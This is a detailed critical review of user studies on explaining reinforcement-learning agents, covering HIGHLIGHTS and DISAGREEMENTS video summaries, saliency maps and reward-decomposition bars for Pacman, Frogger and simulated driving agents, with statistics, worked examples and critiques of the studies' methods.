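On the strategy test, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were more accurate and more satisfied than people who saw random clips. Without saliency maps, they had higher object scores (p = 0.008) and higher satisfaction (p = 0.021). With saliency maps, the difference in object scores was larger (p = 0.00003), and satisfaction was again higher (p = 0.035).

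On the choice test, people averaged 2.1 correct choices with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and 1.63 with random clips (p = 0.014). Guessing would give 1.5, so people who saw random clips did hardly better than chance. The odds ratio is about 2, compared with 5.15 for the same comparison in the 2018 experiment. The two experiments used different agents and clip lengths, so the ratios are only roughly comparable, but the benefit seems smaller here. When both groups also saw saliency maps, the advantage of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was not significant (p = 0.18).

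Satisfaction after the choice test did not rise significantly (p = 0.147), but this is only weak evidence that satisfaction and accuracy diverge. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips without saliency maps were still the most satisfied, and with about 30 people per group, a modest difference in ratings could easily fail to reach significance. Huber and colleagues did not test whether the effect on satisfaction differed between the two tasks.

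Based on the published statistics, these p-values appear to come from one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the direction the researchers predicted. That is defensible because they stated their predictions in advance, but the more usual two-sided tests would give p-values about twice as large. The gains from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV without saliency maps would still be significant for object scores (p ≈ 0.016), satisfaction (p ≈ 0.04) and choices (p ≈ 0.03). The gain in satisfaction among people who saw saliency maps would not be (p ≈ 0.07).

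Each participant saw only one kind of summary, unlike those in 2018, so none of them could express a preference between the two, although Huber and colleagues write in the journal article that participants preferred HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries. The satisfaction result is still useful as separate evidence, because people rated the selected clips more highly without comparing them to the alternative.

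### Saliency maps helped little and may have done harm

Huber and colleagues expected saliency maps to matter more than the choice of clips on the strategy test, since the maps show directly what an agent relies on. Instead, the choice of clips mattered more. The maps did not significantly improve any measure on either test, and the two gains they singled out were marginal. Nine of their statistical tests looked for a benefit from the maps, so chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.1 on average.

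One of these gains was on the choice test, where adding saliency maps to random clips raised the average from 1.63 to 1.95 correct choices (p = 0.062). Huber and colleagues take this as a sign that the maps contain useful information for choosing an agent. However, participants seldom mentioned the maps' green highlighting when explaining their choices, which makes it harder to attribute the gain to the maps. With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, the maps made almost no difference.

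Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, written descriptions of strategy also scored higher with saliency maps, averaging 2.13 points in total over the three agents, compared with 1.50 without the maps (p = 0.088). Most of the improvement came from people noting that the agent attended mainly to the area around Pacman. One wrote that it seemed to be "paying attention to the area directly in front of it". This is a fair reading of the green patches, but it earns a point for every agent, so a participant who wrote it three times would gain 3 points without having noticed any difference between the agents.

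The average object score changed more in the other direction, falling by about half (from 1.5 to 0.73) when random clips came with saliency maps. Huber and colleagues report p = 0.965 for this comparison because they tested only for an improvement. A one-sided test for harm would give about 0.035, which is stronger evidence than there is for either of the gains. Perhaps people selected whatever lay near the green patches, such as normal pellets, and selecting those lowers the score for all three agents. Satisfaction hardly changed (3.17 without the maps and 3.12 with them), so people apparently did not notice that they were doing worse.

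The satisfaction scores of groups with and without saliency maps are not quite comparable, however, because the average for people who saw the maps included an extra rating of how useful the green highlighting was. Several of them disliked it, and one commented that the highlights "didn't seem to help much".

The saliency maps were hard to use, partly because they changed constantly as the video played and partly because interpreting them takes some knowledge of neural networks. Highlighting across many parts of the screen meant that an agent had not yet learned what was important, but some people in pilot studies thought such an agent was good because it seemed to take more into account. Among the 17 participants in the choice test who had taken a course on AI or done research on it, those who saw saliency maps did better. They averaged 2.5 correct choices with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, compared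 with 1.6 for those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips without maps. Each group had only four or five such people, so this is only weak evidence.

Towers and colleagues later found saliency maps even less useful for recognizing goals. Of the four explanations they tested, saliency maps on still images gave the lowest accuracy, 22.5%, slightly below chance. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. These maps came from a different algorithm than those in the 2021 study and were shown without video of the agent, so one faulty technique probably doesn't explain the poor results in both studies. Septon and colleagues cite the 2021 study's weak results as their reason for trying bars that show an agent's expected rewards instead.

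### Good answers without good reasons

Participants also had to justify their answers, and the coder marked justifications that gave no reason or an unrelated one. On the strategy test, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips without saliency maps gave the most such justifications, averaging 0.66 out of three. People who saw random clips with saliency maps had the next-highest average, 0.38.

The group that most often gave no reason for their answers was also the most satisfied, and its object scores were almost the highest of any group. These participants were slightly more confident than the others, spent less time on each agent and paused the videos less often. The clips may have made an agent's strategy seem so obvious that they saw no need to explain their answers, or they may have hurried. Huber and colleagues did not test the finding for significance and present it as an observation to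 investigate further. It did not recur on the choice test.

If the pattern is real, it matters to anyone who relies on a user's judgment of an agent. A correct answer is hard to check when the user gives no reason for it, and a confident user who can't say what they saw may not notice when the next summary is misleading.

### Did people recognize the agents' goals?

Huber and colleagues conclude that summaries help people identify an agent's goals, while saliency maps help them see what information it uses. They report that people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips named the agents' specific goals more often, both when selecting objects and when describing strategies (one participant wrote, "Pacman wanted those ghosts!"). This is the study's most direct evidence about goals, but they report no significance test for it.

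The total object score is a poorer measure of goal recognition, because someone can do well without telling the agents apart. A person who selected only Pacman for all three agents would score 3, more than the average in any group, and one who selected Pacman and blue ghosts every time would score 4. Participants evidently did not answer this way, and the difference between the groups still shows that the clips affected their answers. But the score does not show how much of that difference came from recognizing that one agent's goal was to eat power pills and another's was to avoid ghosts. Comparing how often people selected power pills for the power-pill agent and for the other two would test this more directly.

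The answer key raises another problem, but the two researchers wrote it before the study, so they could not have adjusted it to suit the results. Parts of it also follow directly from the reward functions. For example, power pills clearly matter to an agent that earns reward for nothing else.

Other parts of the scoring depend on the researchers' judgment about what an agent focused on. The regular agent earns reward from normal pellets, yet participants lose half a point for selecting them. The scoring of ghosts is even more doubtful. Huber and colleagues write that the regular agent learns to fear ghosts, but "avoids ghosts" is not listed as a correct or neutral description of that agent, so a participant who notices this behavior and reports it loses a point.

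These judgments may also favor HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Pacman spends most of its time eating normal pellets, so random clips probably show a lot of this, and a viewer could reasonably conclude that pellets matter to the agent. Under the key, viewers are penalized for that answer for all three agents and rewarded for choosing blue ghosts for two of them. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV is likely to select encounters with ghosts because they are high-stakes moments. The scoring is defensible, since four ghosts eaten in a row are worth as much as 300 normal pellets. But part of the advantage may arise because the algorithm selects the kinds of moments that the researchers consider important.

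Huber and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a true record of an agent's reasoning to compare people's answers with, so they used the agents' different reward functions as a substitute. They say the agents may not attend to the objects they are rewarded for as a person would. They think their results suggest this, because saliency maps did not help people identify the agents' goals. But the maps would also have failed to help if they were accurate and people misread them, as some did in the pilot studies.

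Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by asking only about the reward, as Towers and colleagues did. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) tested a different kind of explanation on a similar set of Pacman agents, using altered game images that show what would have to change for the agent to act differently. This time the fear-ghosts agent earned only a small reward for every step it survived, which separated its goal more clearly from the regular agent's. According to Towers and colleagues, participants in the *GANterfactual-RL* study selected the two most important sources of reward for each agent, so the correct answers came from the weights in its reward function.

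## Ranking what an agent values, with and without its reward estimates

Someone who can name an agent's main source of reward may still not know how the agent ranks the others. Septon and colleagues (preprint 2022, published 2023) tested whether people could work out the ranking in two experiments, one with simulated cars and one with Pacman. Participants compared an agent's sources of reward two at a time and said which one the agent valued more. About half of them also saw how much reward the agent expected from each source.

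### Splitting a Q-value into its parts

An ordinary Q-value is a single number, so it hides what kinds of reward the agent expects. Reward decomposition keeps them apart. The agent learns a separate Q-value, Q_c(s, a), for each component c of its reward function, and chooses the action with the highest sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

A single neural network processes the state and branches into several output layers, one for each component. Van Seijen and colleagues proposed this architecture in 2017 to speed up learning, and Juozapaitis and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the separate Q-values could be shown to people as bars. The agent chooses its actions by adding up these Q-values, so the bars show values it uses to decide, unlike saliency maps, which researchers compute after training. In a check by Septon and colleagues, splitting the Q-value did not make the driving agents worse.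 An agent with three output branches earned an average reward of 39, and one with a single branch earned 38.

One of their driving agents, the "Good Citizen", earns 8 for being in the right-most lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up. Suppose it is one lane away from the right-most lane, at normal speed on a clear road. To keep the sums simple, assume it looks only five steps ahead without discounting, takes one action per step, and earns the rewards for lane position and speed at every step. The table shows the total reward for three of its five possible actions if it acts as well as it can afterwards.

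| Action now | Right lane | Changing lanes | Speed | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move right | 5 × 8 = 40 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 47 |
| Speed up | 4 × 8 = 32 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 40 |
| Move left | 3 × 8 = 24 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 35 |

The tall right-lane bar explains why the agent moves right. The two short bars are harder to interpret. For moving right, the speed bar (4) is taller than the lane-changing bar (3), even though a lane change earns three times as much as a step at high speed. This is because the bars show how much reward the agent expects to collect from each source, which depends on how often the reward comes as well as its size. A viewer who ranked the rewards from this state alone would put speed and lane changing in the wrong order.

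### The agents and the right answers

The four driving agents differed only in their rewards. All of them lost 3 points for a crash, which also ended the run.

| Driving agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Right-most lane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

For these agents, the right answers apparently follow the sizes of the rewards. Ranking by reward size would not have worked in Pacman, where Septon and colleagues multiplied the basic rewards by different weights for each of three agents. The basic rewards were 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill, 20 to 160 for each blue ghost eaten in succession, and −10 for dying.

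| Pacman agent | Normal pills | Power pills | Blue ghosts | Dying | Actual priorities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal-pill agent | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 | Normal pills, then power pills, then blue ghosts |
| Power-pill agent | × 0.01 | × 1 | × 0.01 | × 0.01 | Power pills, then the other two equally |
| Blue-ghost agent | × 0.1 | × 0.1 | × 10 | × 0.01 | Blue ghosts, then normal pills, then power pills |

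The normal-pill agent, which uses the basic rewards unchanged, cares most about normal pills and least about ghosts, even though a ghost earns the largest reward and a normal pill the smallest. Septon and colleagues attribute this to the huge number of normal pills in the maze. There are only four power pills, which together are worth no more than 20 normal ones. Scarcity doesn't fully explain why ghosts come last, since eating all four ghosts after a single power pill would earn 300. Presumably the agent seldom expected to catch that many.

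The researchers therefore set the right answers for Pacman by watching each agent's Q-values and actions over several full games. This was sensible, but it favored participants who saw the bars, because the bars show the same kind of number the researchers had used. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have been particularly suited to reward decomposition.

### Four ways of showing an agent

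Each participant was randomly assigned to one of four groups:

| | Without bars | With bars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States drawn at random from the recording | Random videos | Random stills with bars |
| States chosen by HIGHLIGHTS | HIGHLIGHTS videos | HIGHLIGHTS stills with bars |

Each summary had eight scenes for a driving agent and five for a Pacman agent. The researchers used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV for the Pacman summaries. Each video showed the chosen state with the ten states before it and the ten after. People in the groups with bars saw only a still image of the chosen state, because the bars change from one state to the next and take time to read. The driving images had a set of bars for every available action, while the Pacman images had bars only for the action the agent took.

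For each pair of rewards, such as power pills and normal pills, participants chose the one the agent cared about more or answered that it cared about both equally. Guessing should therefore be right about a third of the time. The researchers recruited 164 people for each experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk. After they excluded people who had failed an attention check or finished too quickly, 127 remained in the driving experiment and 159 in the Pacman experiment.

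### The bars helped in both experiments

The table gives the results of Mann-Whitney tests, which compare two groups by ranking everyone's scores. In every comparison with a significant difference, the group named first was more accurate.

| Groups compared | Driving | Pacman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random stills with bars and random videos | U = 736, p = 0.014 | U = 1187, p < 0.001 |
| Random stills with bars and HIGHLIGHTS videos | U = 791, p = 0.017 | U = 1176, p < 0.001 |
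| HIGHLIGHTS stills with bars and random videos | U = 532, p = 0.014 | U = 1286, p < 0.001 |
| HIGHLIGHTS stills with bars and HIGHLIGHTS videos | U = 571, p = 0.018 | U = 1332, p < 0.001 |
| HIGHLIGHTS videos and random videos | Not significant | U = 935, p = 0.002 |
| HIGHLIGHTS stills with bars and random stills with bars | Not significant | Not significant |

Septon and colleagues show average accuracy only in charts and report neither effect sizes nor the number of people in each group, but their U values allow rough estimates of effect size. If every person in one group is paired with every person in the other, U is the number of pairs in which the person from the first group scores higher, with ties counting as half. Dividing U by the total number of pairs gives the chance that a random member of the first group outscores a random member of the second, where 50% means no difference.

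Working backward from the U and p values gives estimates of the group sizes. With those estimates, someone who saw bars would outscore someone who saw only videos about 65% to 68% of the time in the driving experiment, and between 70% and 90% of the time in Pacman. Among people who saw no bars in Pacman, a viewer of HIGHLIGHTS videos would outscore a viewer of random videos about 70% of the time, which is a substantial effect.

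Part of the HIGHLIGHTS effect may come from the instructions. Septon and colleagues illustrate the benefit with one participant's explanation that Pacman "would go for a power pill, eat it and turn around". People who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos had been given almost the same example in their instructions, which described a clip in which Pacman goes straight to a power pill and then returns, and explained that this suggests an interest in power pills. Such clips may be useful mainly to people who have been told how to interpret them.

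Septon and colleagues suggest that HIGHLIGHTS did not help in the driving experiment because cars on a highway can behave in only a few ways. The importance formula may also have contributed, though nobody has tested this. It scored each driving state by the value of the best action minus that of the worst, and the worst action near another car is often a crash, which forfeits all later rewards. HIGHLIGHTS may therefore have picked many near-collisions, in which all four agents would do much the same thing. The Pacman formula subtracts the value of the second-best action instead, so it is less likely to select states merely because one action is disastrous.

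Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writes that the driving results closely match the Pacman results and indicate that the findings generalize well. This is true for the bars, but for video summaries the two experiments gave conflicting results on the main question, whether choosing important moments helps people see what an agent values.

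### Agents with similar preferences

Septon and colleagues found no overall benefit from using HIGHLIGHTS to choose the states shown with bars, but they describe two cases where it seemed to help because the agent valued two rewards almost equally. The Fast and Furious agent earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The blue-ghost agent's Q-values were only slightly higher for ghosts than for normal pills. The table shows how often people correctly identified the agent's preference.

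| Group | Fast and Furious: speed over lane changes | Blue-ghost agent: ghosts over normal pills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random videos | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS videos | 26% | 30% |
| Random stills with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS stills with bars | 55% | 31% |

For the driving agent, the bars again had the larger effect, raising accuracy by 26 percentage points with random states and 29 with HIGHLIGHTS states. HIGHLIGHTS added 8 points without bars and 11 with them. The 95% confidence intervals for the two groups with bars overlap a good deal (34% to 54% and 41% to 69%), and Septon and colleagues report no significance test for the difference between these groups.

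For the blue-ghost agent, HIGHLIGHTS helped more than the bars did, but even the best group's 31% was slightly below chance. HIGHLIGHTS therefore seems to have made people less wrong about this agent without showing them what it preferred. The paper gives the same confidence interval (17% to 46%) for random stills with bars and HIGHLIGHTS stills with bars, which is probably a copying error and leaves the uncertainty for one group unclear.

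The small gap in Q-values is puzzling because, with the published weights, the first ghost is worth 2,000 times as much to this agent as a normal pill (200 versus 0.1). Septon and colleagues don't explain why the expected totals are nearly equal. Both cases were also picked from seven agents after the overall comparison had shown no difference, so they are more a reason for a further experiment than a finding.

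### Still images and moving pictures

Everyone who saw bars saw still images, and everyone else saw videos, so the experiments measured the combined effect of adding bars and removing motion. People with bars could not see what the agent did before or after the chosen moment, so the bars may have helped more than the results suggest. Alternatively, a still image may be easier to study than a short clip, in which case some of the gain came from the format. A group that saw stills without bars would have helped separate the two effects.

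The format also affects the comparison between HIGHLIGHTS and random states. HIGHLIGHTS is designed to choose clips, and a single frame can't show Pacman turning to chase a ghost. This makes it less surprising that the choice of states made no overall difference to people who had bars.

Septon and colleagues nevertheless recommend showing explanations of single decisions on still images. They base this partly on the earlier study by Huber and colleagues, in which saliency maps on videos helped little. But the two studies differed in the type of explanation and the format, so comparing them can't show which change caused the different results.

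The scores from the two studies are also hard to compare because guessing affects them differently. *GANterfactual-RL*, the later study by Huber and colleagues that used altered game images, compares its own result (50% of the maximum score) with 60% for reward decomposition and 37% for the study with saliency maps. Huber takes the high score for reward decomposition as evidence for preferring explanations built into the agent. However, guessing would score about 33% in the ranking test, while in the saliency study it could score below zero because wrong answers could lose points. The 50% also seems too low, since *GANterfactual-RL* reports an average of 1.65 points out of 3, which is 55%.

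### Satisfaction and confidence hardly changed

Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5 and their agreement with five satisfaction statements from 1 to 7. The table shows these ratings alongside the accuracy results.

| Group | Driving: accuracy | Driving: satisfaction and confidence | Pacman: accuracy | Pacman: satisfaction | Pacman: confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
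| Random videos | Below both groups with bars | No difference between groups | Lowest | 4.93 | No substantial difference between groups |
| HIGHLIGHTS videos | Below both groups with bars | Same | Above random videos, below both groups with bars | 5.34 to 5.39 | Same |
| Random stills with bars | Above both video groups | Same | Above both video groups | 5.34 to 5.39 | Same |
| HIGHLIGHTS stills with bars | Above both video groups | Same | Above both video groups | 5.34 to 5.39 | Same |

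In the driving experiment, adding the bars raised accuracy but did not change satisfaction or confidence. In Pacman, the group that saw random videos was the least accurate and the least satisfied, though Huber reports that the difference in satisfaction was not significant. People who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos were clearly less accurate than those who saw bars, but about as satisfied.

Differences in what people were rating may have hidden some of the effect. The statements referred to videos or to graphs, apparently depending on the group, so a 5.3 for a familiar-looking game clip may not mean the same as a 5.3 for a bar chart. Another possible reason, according to Huber, is that each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so those without bars didn't know what they were missing, while those with bars could concentrate on the faults of what they had. Huber suggests letting the same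 people try several kinds and compare them.

### When people could compare explanations

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) had already run an experiment of that kind in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*. They used three of the driving agents (all but Basic) and added a new type of video that shows, side by side, what happened after the agent's chosen action and what would have happened after its second choice. In their first study, 115 participants each saw one type of explanation, as in the earlier experiments. In their second, 49 participants each saw three types, each with a different agent.

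*Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023), a short early account of this work, describes the same ranking task, again with the option to say the agent was indifferent. Guessing should therefore be right about a third of the time. Where the table gives two numbers, the first is from the first study.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Satisfaction (1 to 7) | Confidence (1 to 5) |
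| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary video summary (first study only) | 31% | 5.40 | Not reported |
| Videos of two outcomes | 42%, 40% | 4.90, 5.16 | 4.04, 3.93 |
| Bars | 45%, 48% | 5.06, 5.06 | 3.80, 4.02 |
| Videos of two outcomes with bars | 64%, 63% | 5.29, 5.04 | 4.03, 3.83 |

In both studies, people were significantly more accurate with the new videos and the bars together than with any alternative. This result shows that bars can help when they accompany video, which weakens the case for using only still images. But the new videos showed a second possible future as well as motion, so the gain can't be credited to motion alone.

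None of the differences in satisfaction or confidence was significant. In the first study, people who saw ordinary video summaries were the most satisfied, although their accuracy was no better than guessing. In the second, the average satisfaction scores were in exactly the opposite order to accuracy, but the satisfaction scores were so close that this may be chance.

In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants (57%) ranked the videos without bars first among the three explanations, even though those videos had produced the lowest accuracy. The combination had produced the highest accuracy, but 26 participants (53%) ranked it last. Amitai and colleagues suspect mental overload, and one participant called the combination "too confusing". The order may also have contributed, because people always saw the combination last and may have been tired by then. Under Huber's account, people who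 could compare the explanations should have preferred the one that had helped them most, but most of these participants did not.

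## Summaries that show where two policies differ

The two-outcome videos by Amitai, Septon and Amir show an agent's choice beside its second choice. An earlier algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, shows the choices of two different agents side by side. Amitai and Amir designed it for people choosing between agents, such as a buyer comparing self-driving cars. Their paper, *I Don't Think So* (2022), compares it with HIGHLIGHTS in two experiments.

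### Why highlight reels of two good agents can look alike

HIGHLIGHTS summarizes each agent separately, using only that agent's Q-values. If two agents are both competent, it will often rate the same states as important for both, because some moments are critical for anyone playing the game. In Frogger, the arcade game that Amitai and Amir used, a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river, hopping across logs to reach a lily pad. When a car is about to hit the frog, any competent agent has a lot to lose and moves the frog out of the way. Two such agents can therefore have nearly identical summaries even if they always take different routes across the river.

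Two reels can also show entirely different situations. A viewer might see one agent dodge a car and the other cross the river, without learning how either would have handled the other's situation.

Similar-looking summaries should be less of a problem when one agent is much weaker, because it will fail at moments the strong one survives. In a preliminary experiment, Amitai and Amir confirmed that HIGHLIGHTS summaries help people compare Frogger agents with very different skills. They expected people to struggle when both agents were reasonably good.

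### The DISAGREEMENTS algorithm

The algorithm runs two agents through the same game. One of them, the Leader, plays, while the other, the Disagreer, takes over briefly whenever it would have acted differently:

1. Let the Leader play. In every state, look up the action that each agent's policy would choose.
2. If the two actions differ, save the state as a disagreement state.
3. Let the Disagreer play on from there for h steps and record the states it reaches. In the experiments, h was 5 for Frogger and 10 for driving.
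4. Return the game to the saved state and let the Leader continue until the next disagreement.
5. After ten games, pair each of the Disagreer's branches with what the Leader did from the same state. Rank the pairs by importance and put the top five in the summary, leaving out any that overlap too much or end in the same place.
6. Swap the agents' roles and repeat, which produces a second summary.

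Swapping roles matters because the Leader's choices determine which situations arise. If a very cautious driver always led, the pair might never get into heavy traffic, and viewers would not see how the two agents differ there.

Each clip shows both agents on one screen, moving together at first and then separating. In an example from Amitai (2023), *Enhancing User Understanding of Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Visual Explanations*, two simulated cars start from the same position, and then one stays in the top lane while the other moves to the bottom lane.

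Two policies can differ in many states, often without consequence, so the ranking in step 5 largely determines what viewers see. In the first version of *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) considered ranking disagreements by how strongly each agent's Q-values favored its own action over the other agent's. But two agents can each rate the other's action as poor and still end up in the same place a few steps later, for example after overtaking a car on different sides. Amitai and Amir therefore compared the states the agents reach at the end of their branches.

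The Q-values of two agents may be on different scales, so the algorithm first converts each agent's values to a scale from 0 to 1:

Q′(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − min Q) / (max Q − min Q),

where the minimum and maximum cover all of that agent's states and actions. If an agent's Q-values run from −20 to 80, a Q-value of 60 becomes 0.8. An agent's value for a state is its highest converted Q-value there. Adding the Leader's value and the Disagreer's value gives the state's total value:

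V(s) = V_L(s) + V_D(s).

The importance of a disagreement is the gap in total value between the two end states, s_L for the Leader and s_D for the Disagreer:

Im = |V(s_L) − V(s_D)|.

Suppose the Leader hops onto a log while the Disagreer waits on the riverbank. Five steps later, the Leader's frog is close to a lily pad. The Leader estimates that state's value at 0.8 and the Disagreer estimates it at 0.7, for a total of 1.5. The Disagreer's frog is still on the bank, a state the Leader values at 0.4 and the Disagreer at 0.3, for a total of 0.7. The importance of this disagreement is 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8. In another disagreement, the two frogs go around a car on different sides and end up on neighboring squares with total values of 1.1 and 1.0. Its importance is 0.1, so it ranks far below the first.

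### Choosing the better Frogger player

In the first experiment, 74 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk compared three Frogger agents. The Expert agent trained for 2,000 games. The LimitedVision agent also trained for 2,000 games but was less able to see oncoming cars, and the Mid-range agent trained for 1,000 games.

Each participant saw one kind of summary. People in the HIGHLIGHTS group watched a separate video of each agent, while people in the DISAGREEMENTS group watched two videos that each showed both agents, with the roles swapped. Participants chose which agent in each pair played better and earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice.

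| Pair | Average game scores | Lead of DISAGREEMENTS in correct choices | p-value | Highest possible success rate with HIGHLIGHTS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert and LimitedVision | 110,000 and 55,000 | 49 percentage points | < 0.0001 | 51% |
| Expert and Mid-range | 110,000 and 50,000 | 49 percentage points | < 0.0001 | 51% |
| LimitedVision and Mid-range | 55,000 and 50,000 | 24 percentage points | 0.018 | 76% |

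The leads in the table come from the effect sizes that Amitai and Amir reported in 2021 (0.488, 0.486 and 0.244). They used the rank-biserial correlation, which for right-or-wrong answers equals the difference between two groups' success rates. The last column gives the highest success rate the HIGHLIGHTS group could have had, which assumes that the DISAGREEMENTS group was always right. This is 51% for the first two pairs, so people who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos did little or no better than chance at recognizing an agent that scored at least twice as many points as its rival.

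Participants' explanations suggest that one of the five clips in the Expert's HIGHLIGHTS summary was largely responsible. In it, the frog looks hesitant as it leaps between logs. One participant wrote that the Expert "seems very indecisive" while the Mid-range agent "seems to have a plan". The opening clips in the 2018 Pacman study had a similar effect, making the strongest agent look reckless.

Amitai and Amir set out to solve a different problem, arguing that separate summaries of good agents may look too much alike. Here, viewers saw a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. DISAGREEMENTS could help in this case too, because it would show viewers both the Expert hopping between logs and what the other agent does from the same starting point.

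The clip also makes it harder to say how much DISAGREEMENTS helps. Its lead was twice as large on the two pairs that included the Expert as on the pair that didn't, and some of that difference may come from one unlucky clip that HIGHLIGHTS would not select every time. The 24-point lead on the pair without the Expert is a more cautious estimate, but it is less certain which of those two agents is better, because their average scores differ by only 10% and each average comes from just ten games.

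Participants' ratings showed little of this benefit. Satisfaction was slightly higher with DISAGREEMENTS, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.17), and neither were any of the differences in confidence. Amitai and Amir compared confidence only among people who had chosen correctly, reasoning that confidence in a wrong choice is undesirable. This excluded at least about half the HIGHLIGHTS group on the two pairs with the Expert, which makes a difference hard to detect. The comparison also doesn't show how confident people were when they wrongly rejected the Expert, which is the more worrying case for someone about to rely on an agent.

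### Is it the contrast or the format?

Apart from the choice of moments, DISAGREEMENTS videos differed from HIGHLIGHTS videos in showing both agents on one screen, and Amitai and Amir slowed them down so that viewers could follow both. Either change might help people compare agents even if the moments were chosen at random.

*Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) reports an experiment that helps separate these effects, because every clip showed two agents together. The agents were simulated robots that had to reach a goal through a crowd of ten people without touching anyone. The robots were three snapshots from one training run, with average rewards of 10.0, 16.5 and 21.5.

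A robot of this kind can choose any speed and direction, so two robots will almost never choose exactly the same action. The definition in DISAGREEMENTS would count nearly every state as a disagreement, which makes it useless here. Du and colleagues instead used a search algorithm that controls the crowd to make the two robots behave as differently as possible. It adds up the squared differences between the robots' actions, then adds a score for how far apart their final states are. The final-state score is needed because two robots that kept making opposite moves back and forth would have very different actions without ever moving far apart.

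The baseline clips showed the same pairs of robots but with randomly chosen crowd movements. The reported totals imply that each of the 40 participants judged both kinds of clip.

| Measure | Random clips | Contrasting clips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the better robot of a pair (chance 50%) | 54% | 95% |
| Put all three robots in the right order (chance 17%) | 30% | 65% |
| Called choosing between a pair "very easy" | 28% | 56% |
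| Called choosing between a pair "very hard" | 8% | 0% |

Showing two robots together helped little when the clips were random, since people chose correctly only 54% of the time. Most of the benefit came from the choice of situations. Du and colleagues did not include a HIGHLIGHTS summary, so their results don't show whether contrasting clips would also beat clips of important moments shown in the same format.

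In this study, people's sense of how easy the task was rose with their accuracy, but it was not always reliable. Of the participants who ranked the three robots from random clips, about 80% agreed that it had been easy to tell their worst-ranked robot from their middle-ranked one, but only 30% had put the robots in the right order.

### What driving agents care about

In their second experiment, Amitai and Amir tested whether people could recognize differences in goals rather than skill, using agents that drive on a simulated highway. All the agents earned reward for avoiding collisions, and each had further goals:

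- ClearLane earned reward for driving fast and for keeping its distance from the car ahead.
- SocialDistance earned reward for keeping its distance from all the cars nearest to it.
- FastRight earned reward for driving fast and for staying in the right-most lane, which appears at the bottom of the screen.

This time, each of the 45 participants saw both kinds of summary, so they could say which they preferred. They compared FastRight with ClearLane and with SocialDistance. The researchers left out the third pair because those two agents had similar goals. For each pair, participants answered two questions about which trait was more dominant in the agents, and the reward functions determined the right answers.

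Participants did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS on FastRight and SocialDistance (p = 0.014). Most of the difference came from one question on which they did badly with HIGHLIGHTS. By coincidence, every HIGHLIGHTS clip of SocialDistance showed it in the bottom lane, where FastRight earns its reward. A viewer could easily have concluded that SocialDistance favored that lane.

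On one question about ClearLane and FastRight, people did worse with DISAGREEMENTS, though not significantly (p = 0.187). Some clips showed ClearLane in a lane with no other cars, so it could drive faster than FastRight and seemed to give less priority to keeping its distance than it really did.

Amitai and Amir predicted that DISAGREEMENTS would be better than HIGHLIGHTS for showing how agents differ, and they conclude that it is at least as useful. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because a non-significant result from 45 people can't rule out that DISAGREEMENTS is worse for some questions.

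Most participants said the two methods were equally beneficial. Among the rest, more people found DISAGREEMENTS helpful and free of irrelevant information, but more found HIGHLIGHTS pleasing. The researchers had expected people to prefer DISAGREEMENTS, partly because they thought it would be more visually appealing. Satisfaction and confidence again did not differ significantly between the methods.

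### How the importance formula can miss a difference in goals

The importance formula may be another reason for the weaker results with driving agents. It adds the two agents' Q-value estimates together, so a disagreement ranks highly when both agents' estimates are high for one end state and low for the other. This works well for finding moments when one agent does better than the other, but poorly for agents with different goals, because their estimates can cancel out.

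For example, suppose FastRight ends up in the right-most lane close behind another car, while SocialDistance ends up alone in a different lane. FastRight's estimates are 0.9 for its own end state and 0.4 for SocialDistance's, while SocialDistance's estimates for the same two states are 0.4 and 0.9. Both end states then have a total value of 1.3, so the importance of the disagreement is zero, even though the clip would clearly show how the agents' goals differ. A moment when one of the cars is about to crash would rank much higher, because both agents assign a low value to crashing.

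Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) make a broader version of this criticism in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They write that earlier methods, including DISAGREEMENTS, capture only differences in ability, where one agent is better trained, and miss differences in preference, where both agents are competent but follow different strategies.

A disagreement counts as a difference in preference only if it meets three conditions. Each agent must strongly favor the action it chose, both must value the disagreement state about equally, and the value each gives its own end state must be about the same. FastRight and SocialDistance meet the last condition in the example, because each values its own end state at 0.9.

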